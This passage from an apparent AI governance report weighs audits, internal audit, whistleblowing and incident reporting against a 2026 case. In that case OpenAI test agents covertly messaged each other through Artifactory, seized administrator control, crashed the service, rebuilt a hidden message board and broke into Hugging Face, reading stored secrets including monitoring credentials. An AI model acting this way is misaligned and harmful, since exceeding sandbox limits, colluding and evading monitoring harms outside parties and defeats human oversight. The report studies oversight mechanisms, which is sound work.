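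### Whether a yearly audit would have caught it

The warning signs appeared over about seven weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Exchanged messages through Artifactory and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around that time |
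| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the intrusion and took the service offline |
| July 7–8 | Built a new message board after hacking tests resumed | Leaders of the incident response had not known about the old one |
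| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19 |

To prevent the attack, an auditor would ideally have arrived in the 46 days between May 26 and July 11. A one-day visit on a random day of the year would have had about a 13% chance of falling in that period. A 30-day audit would have had about a 21% chance of overlapping with it, and a 90-day audit about 37%. Even then, the auditor would have needed to look at the research systems and recognize what was happening. A yearly audit would therefore probably not have caught the agents' activity in time.

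An audit might still have found the weaknesses that made the attack possible. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had historically focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and gave less attention to research tests. An auditor who visited months earlier could have asked how the company would notice an agent misbehaving during a hacking test, and found the answer unsatisfactory. Many research tasks also used the same Artifactory credentials, which a security specialist might have questioned.

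The outcome would have depended on the audit's scope. An AAL-1 auditor who tested the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no reason to examine Artifactory. A compliance auditor might have examined it and still passed the company, if the company had not promised in its safety framework to monitor research tests. An adequacy audit at AAL-2 would have had the best chance of flagging the problem.

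A review triggered by an incident looks more promising than a yearly visit. If OpenAI had needed outside approval to resume hacking tests after the failure of Artifactory, a reviewer could have compared the June 27 alert with the intrusion that staff found on July 5. Together, they were strong evidence that agents were cooperating to get around the company's controls. But nobody outside the company had yet reported any harm, so the failure would probably not have met a narrow legal definition of a serious incident. A rule requiring such reviews would have to cover near misses, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system.

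OpenAI's remedy is wider monitoring. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and METR's investigation did not check it. Staff had investigated an alert in June without stopping the test, so better alerts would not have been enough by themselves.

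The company now also expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could test this rule by staging an alert without warning the people on duty.

AI agents could also interfere with the monitoring. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of a cybersecurity monitoring tool. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool. But an AAL-3 audit assumes that monitoring works as intended, and that assumption would need regular testing.

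### Information between audits

**Internal audit.** Many large companies have an internal audit team that reports to the board, so that the managers it checks do not control its findings. Gomez and colleagues recommend that frontier developers consider one. The team could be in-house, outsourced, or led by an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. In principle, it has unrestricted access to information, and it can start a new investigation without negotiating a contract. Employees can also examine secret material with less risk of a leak than a succession of outside firms.

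At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' messages in late May, but the people leading the response in July did not know about them. An internal auditor with access to both groups could have connected the two. But the board may want to release a model as much as the managers do, and the public does not usually see internal audit reports. The EU's Code of Practice commits developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them decide who provides it. An outside auditor could make internal audit more credible by reading its past reports and checking what managers did about each finding.

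Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, such as an unreported model or a forged test record. They are most valuable where AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are weakest, in detecting deliberate concealment. But an employee has to notice the problem, recognize its importance and be willing to risk their career to report it.

Whistleblowing also works better when people are hiding a problem than when they are confused about it. The staff who saw the message board in May might not have thought anyone was doing anything wrong. A channel that let staff report odd behaviour by models without accusing a colleague would be more useful in such cases.

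If several developers' agents escape from similar test environments, a regulator that receives every incident report can warn the other developers. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. Regulators should therefore also take reports from victims, who may know about an attack first without knowing which AI developer was responsible.

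An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's log by comparing it with what employees report. Suppose the log lists 40 incidents, and employees separately tell the auditor about ten, of which eight are in the log. If the two lists are independent, the log contains about 80% of all incidents, which implies a total of around 50. The true number is probably higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither. Even so, the auditor would know from the two unlogged incidents that the log is incomplete, and could start by investigating those.
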